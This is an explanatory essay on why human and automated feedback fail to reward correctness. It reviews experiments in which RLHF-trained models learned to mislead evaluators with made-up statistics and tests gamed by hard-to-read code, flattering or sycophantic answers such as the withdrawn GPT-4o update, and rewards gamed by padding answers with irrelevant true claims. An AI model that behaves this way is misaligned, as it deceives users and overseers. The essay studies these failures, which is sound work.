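Learning from labellers works best on closed-domain tasks, where the answer should come from a supplied text. A labeller who has both an article and its summary can check each claim in the summary against the article without knowing the subject. But summaries, questions about a supplied text and requests to extract information made up only about 9% of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data. Questions without a supplied text made up another 12%.

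An answer can seem to match a supplied document and still be false. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document says the novel was published in 1949, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it that year, when in fact he wrote it in 1948. A hurried labeller would find the date in the document and approve the answer.

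### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can raise approval without raising correctness. They used two tasks that have known right answers but are hard for people to judge quickly.

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the passage but only three minutes per question, and reading 5,000 tokens normally takes about 15 minutes.

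**Programming.** A 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs to solve set problems. A program was correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, about 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with about two simple tests of their own. The evaluators were ten experienced student programmers, who could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it.

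Evaluators judged 250 problems for each task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

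Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged more than half of the trained model's answers.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540), so they hadn't become careless. Depending on the reward, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result either.

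The answers had become more convincing. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a false argument because of the made-up economic statistics it quoted. Programs written after training were harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but failed nearly three-quarters of the official ones.

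Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs by examining the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had been almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### Why the experiment is disputed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (1 December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the experiment's code and question whether this was a fair test of RLHF.

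The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but had no way to check it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. In their rerun of the original setup, the policy learned to choose the same letter almost every time, whatever the question.

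The researchers then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run they kept the new model and the reasoning, but hid the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

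Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would still fool people more often. They also tested only one of the three rewards. They found less serious flaws in the programming task, where the policy received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems and had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programming.

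The original researchers reply that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This defence is reasonable for the reward model, since labellers often can't check what they read. It is less convincing for the policy, because a model that isn't given the relevant part of a story can't learn to answer correctly, however good the reward is.

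Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that real people approved wrong answers more often after training, but the critique changes the likely reason. The reading model had little chance of being right, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise its score. A similar problem could arise outside the laboratory whenever a question is beyond a model's knowledge. The results are much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, especially with current models, which are far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter ones in the study.

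Chandna and colleagues' own result supports the objection that reward models can generalise. Visitors to Chatbot Arena never judged these reading questions, but a reward model trained on their votes helped the policy find true answers when both models had the full text. Because the evidence was in the text, this doesn't show that the same reward model could recognise a wrong drug dose with nothing to check it against.

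### Confident and agreeable answers

A confident tone alone can raise people's approval of an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements when they were checking for errors, so asking people whether an answer is accurate instead of which one they prefer doesn't fully solve the problem.

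The researchers found that people's overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. They also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. They suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators or combining several people's judgements.

InstructGPT's hedging seems to conflict with this, but OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility. Whether labellers reward caution or confidence, they can make the same mistake of judging how certain an answer sounds without checking whether that certainty is justified.

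People may also favour answers that agree with them. Wen and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, flattering users or echoing their views. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure the sea is salty because of whale tears. Am I right?" A hired labeller probably doesn't share this belief and has no reason to feel flattered by a yes. The user believes it and wants to be right, so the user's own rating is more likely to reward agreement.

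In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had looked good in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

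Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the reading experiment shows how strong the effect is when hired annotators supply the feedback.

### How well reward models recognise correct answers

Researchers can test reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, where guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues report results for 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on two such tests covering subjects like mathematics, code and general knowledge.

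| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.8% | 75.1% |
| JudgeBench | 53.2% | 73.4% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest on both tests, and no other model exceeded 70% on either. High scores on other benchmarks did not reliably predict high scores on these two. Two models tied at 76.7% on the broader benchmark RewardBench 2, but on PPE Correctness one scored 63.2% and the other 54.8%.

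Some of these errors can be detected. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. When it set aside the 30% of choices it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five kinds of correctness task. The gain was 6.2 points in mathematics and 1.9 on a test of broad knowledge.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested how well reward models predict preferences when neither answer has an obvious fault. The researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They first removed texts with factual inconsistencies, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then rated the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers also left out pairs that differed greatly in length.

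Four standard reward models, which each produce a single score, predicted the annotators' preferences only 52.7% of the time on average. According to the paper, reward models reach 95% on an earlier benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors rather than recognise good writing.

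The researchers' headline result of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging comes from the best of three models, on the English pairs only. The three models average about 65% across both languages. The results for the standard models also need some caution, because two of these models have the same English accuracy in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. And since the researchers accepted a pair if two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, even a perfect model of one person's taste couldn't reach 100%.

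The conclusion is more convincing for obvious errors than for errors in general. RM-Mistral-7B, a standard reward model tested in both studies, predicted writing preferences with 62.6% accuracy in English and 55.6% in Chinese. It scored 62.1% and 56.4% on the two correctness tests, so it was no better at finding subtle errors than at predicting taste. We would expect this if reward models mainly learn about faults that labellers can see. But difficult mathematics is also hard for small language models, so the errors labellers miss may not be the only cause.

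### Checking answers directly

When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers don't need to predict a labeller's approval. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a key or run code against tests, and training can use the result as the reward, which a confident tone doesn't raise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The check can still be incomplete. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from running the program on only two simple tests. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' judgements (0.59) than real correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as two evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). When the researchers rewarded complete correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

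Nobody could write a complete set of tests for most of the requests customers sent to InstructGPT. A program can't determine which of two bedtime stories is better. It can't easily check an explanation of the sea either, because the explanation may contain a dozen claims that each need outside evidence, and some may be only partly true.

Ma and colleagues tried to extend the idea to open questions by changing what annotators do. One person marked whether each sentence in an answer matched the supplied documents. Another used web searches and reference works to judge whether it was true, and briefly explained why. A reward model trained on these judgements learned from people who had the time and tools to check. This addresses the second step of the argument about hidden errors, because annotators who can find out the truth can base their choices on it.

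Given several answers to the same question, even the best version of the reward model identified the one with the largest share of false sentences only 37% of the time, compared with 32% for a model trained on one correctness score per answer. Training a policy with this reward model still improved correctness by as much as 30%.

### Rewards for true but irrelevant claims

Some developers automate fact-checking instead. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, and a second step looks for evidence supporting each one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce five methods that train models for factual accuracy. None reproduced in full. When the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, none improved substantially on the original model.

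One of the methods, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main part is

`supported claims / (1 + all claims)`

Suppose an explanation of the salty sea makes ten claims, and the checker finds evidence for eight. The reward is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true facts about whales, the reward rises to 18/21, or 0.86, even though the two unsupported claims are still there and the child has more to read. The full reward also includes a language model's judgement of relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that this judgement had little influence, and that the total reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

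Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with this reward. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers, so this model didn't pad its answers more than the others. It had also received only a tenth of the published training. The experiment shows that a model could raise the reward by padding, but not that this one learned to.

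Other rewards encouraged models to say less. After training with a method called FAITH, the model's biographies had the highest share of supported claims of any method, but they contained only 0.6 claims on average. Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model therefore earns more by declining when it expects to be right less than two-thirds of the time, which may suit medical questions better than trivia.

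The automatic fact-checker also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers independently examined 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on its verdicts would therefore penalise many true statements, especially when a web search finds little evidence for them.
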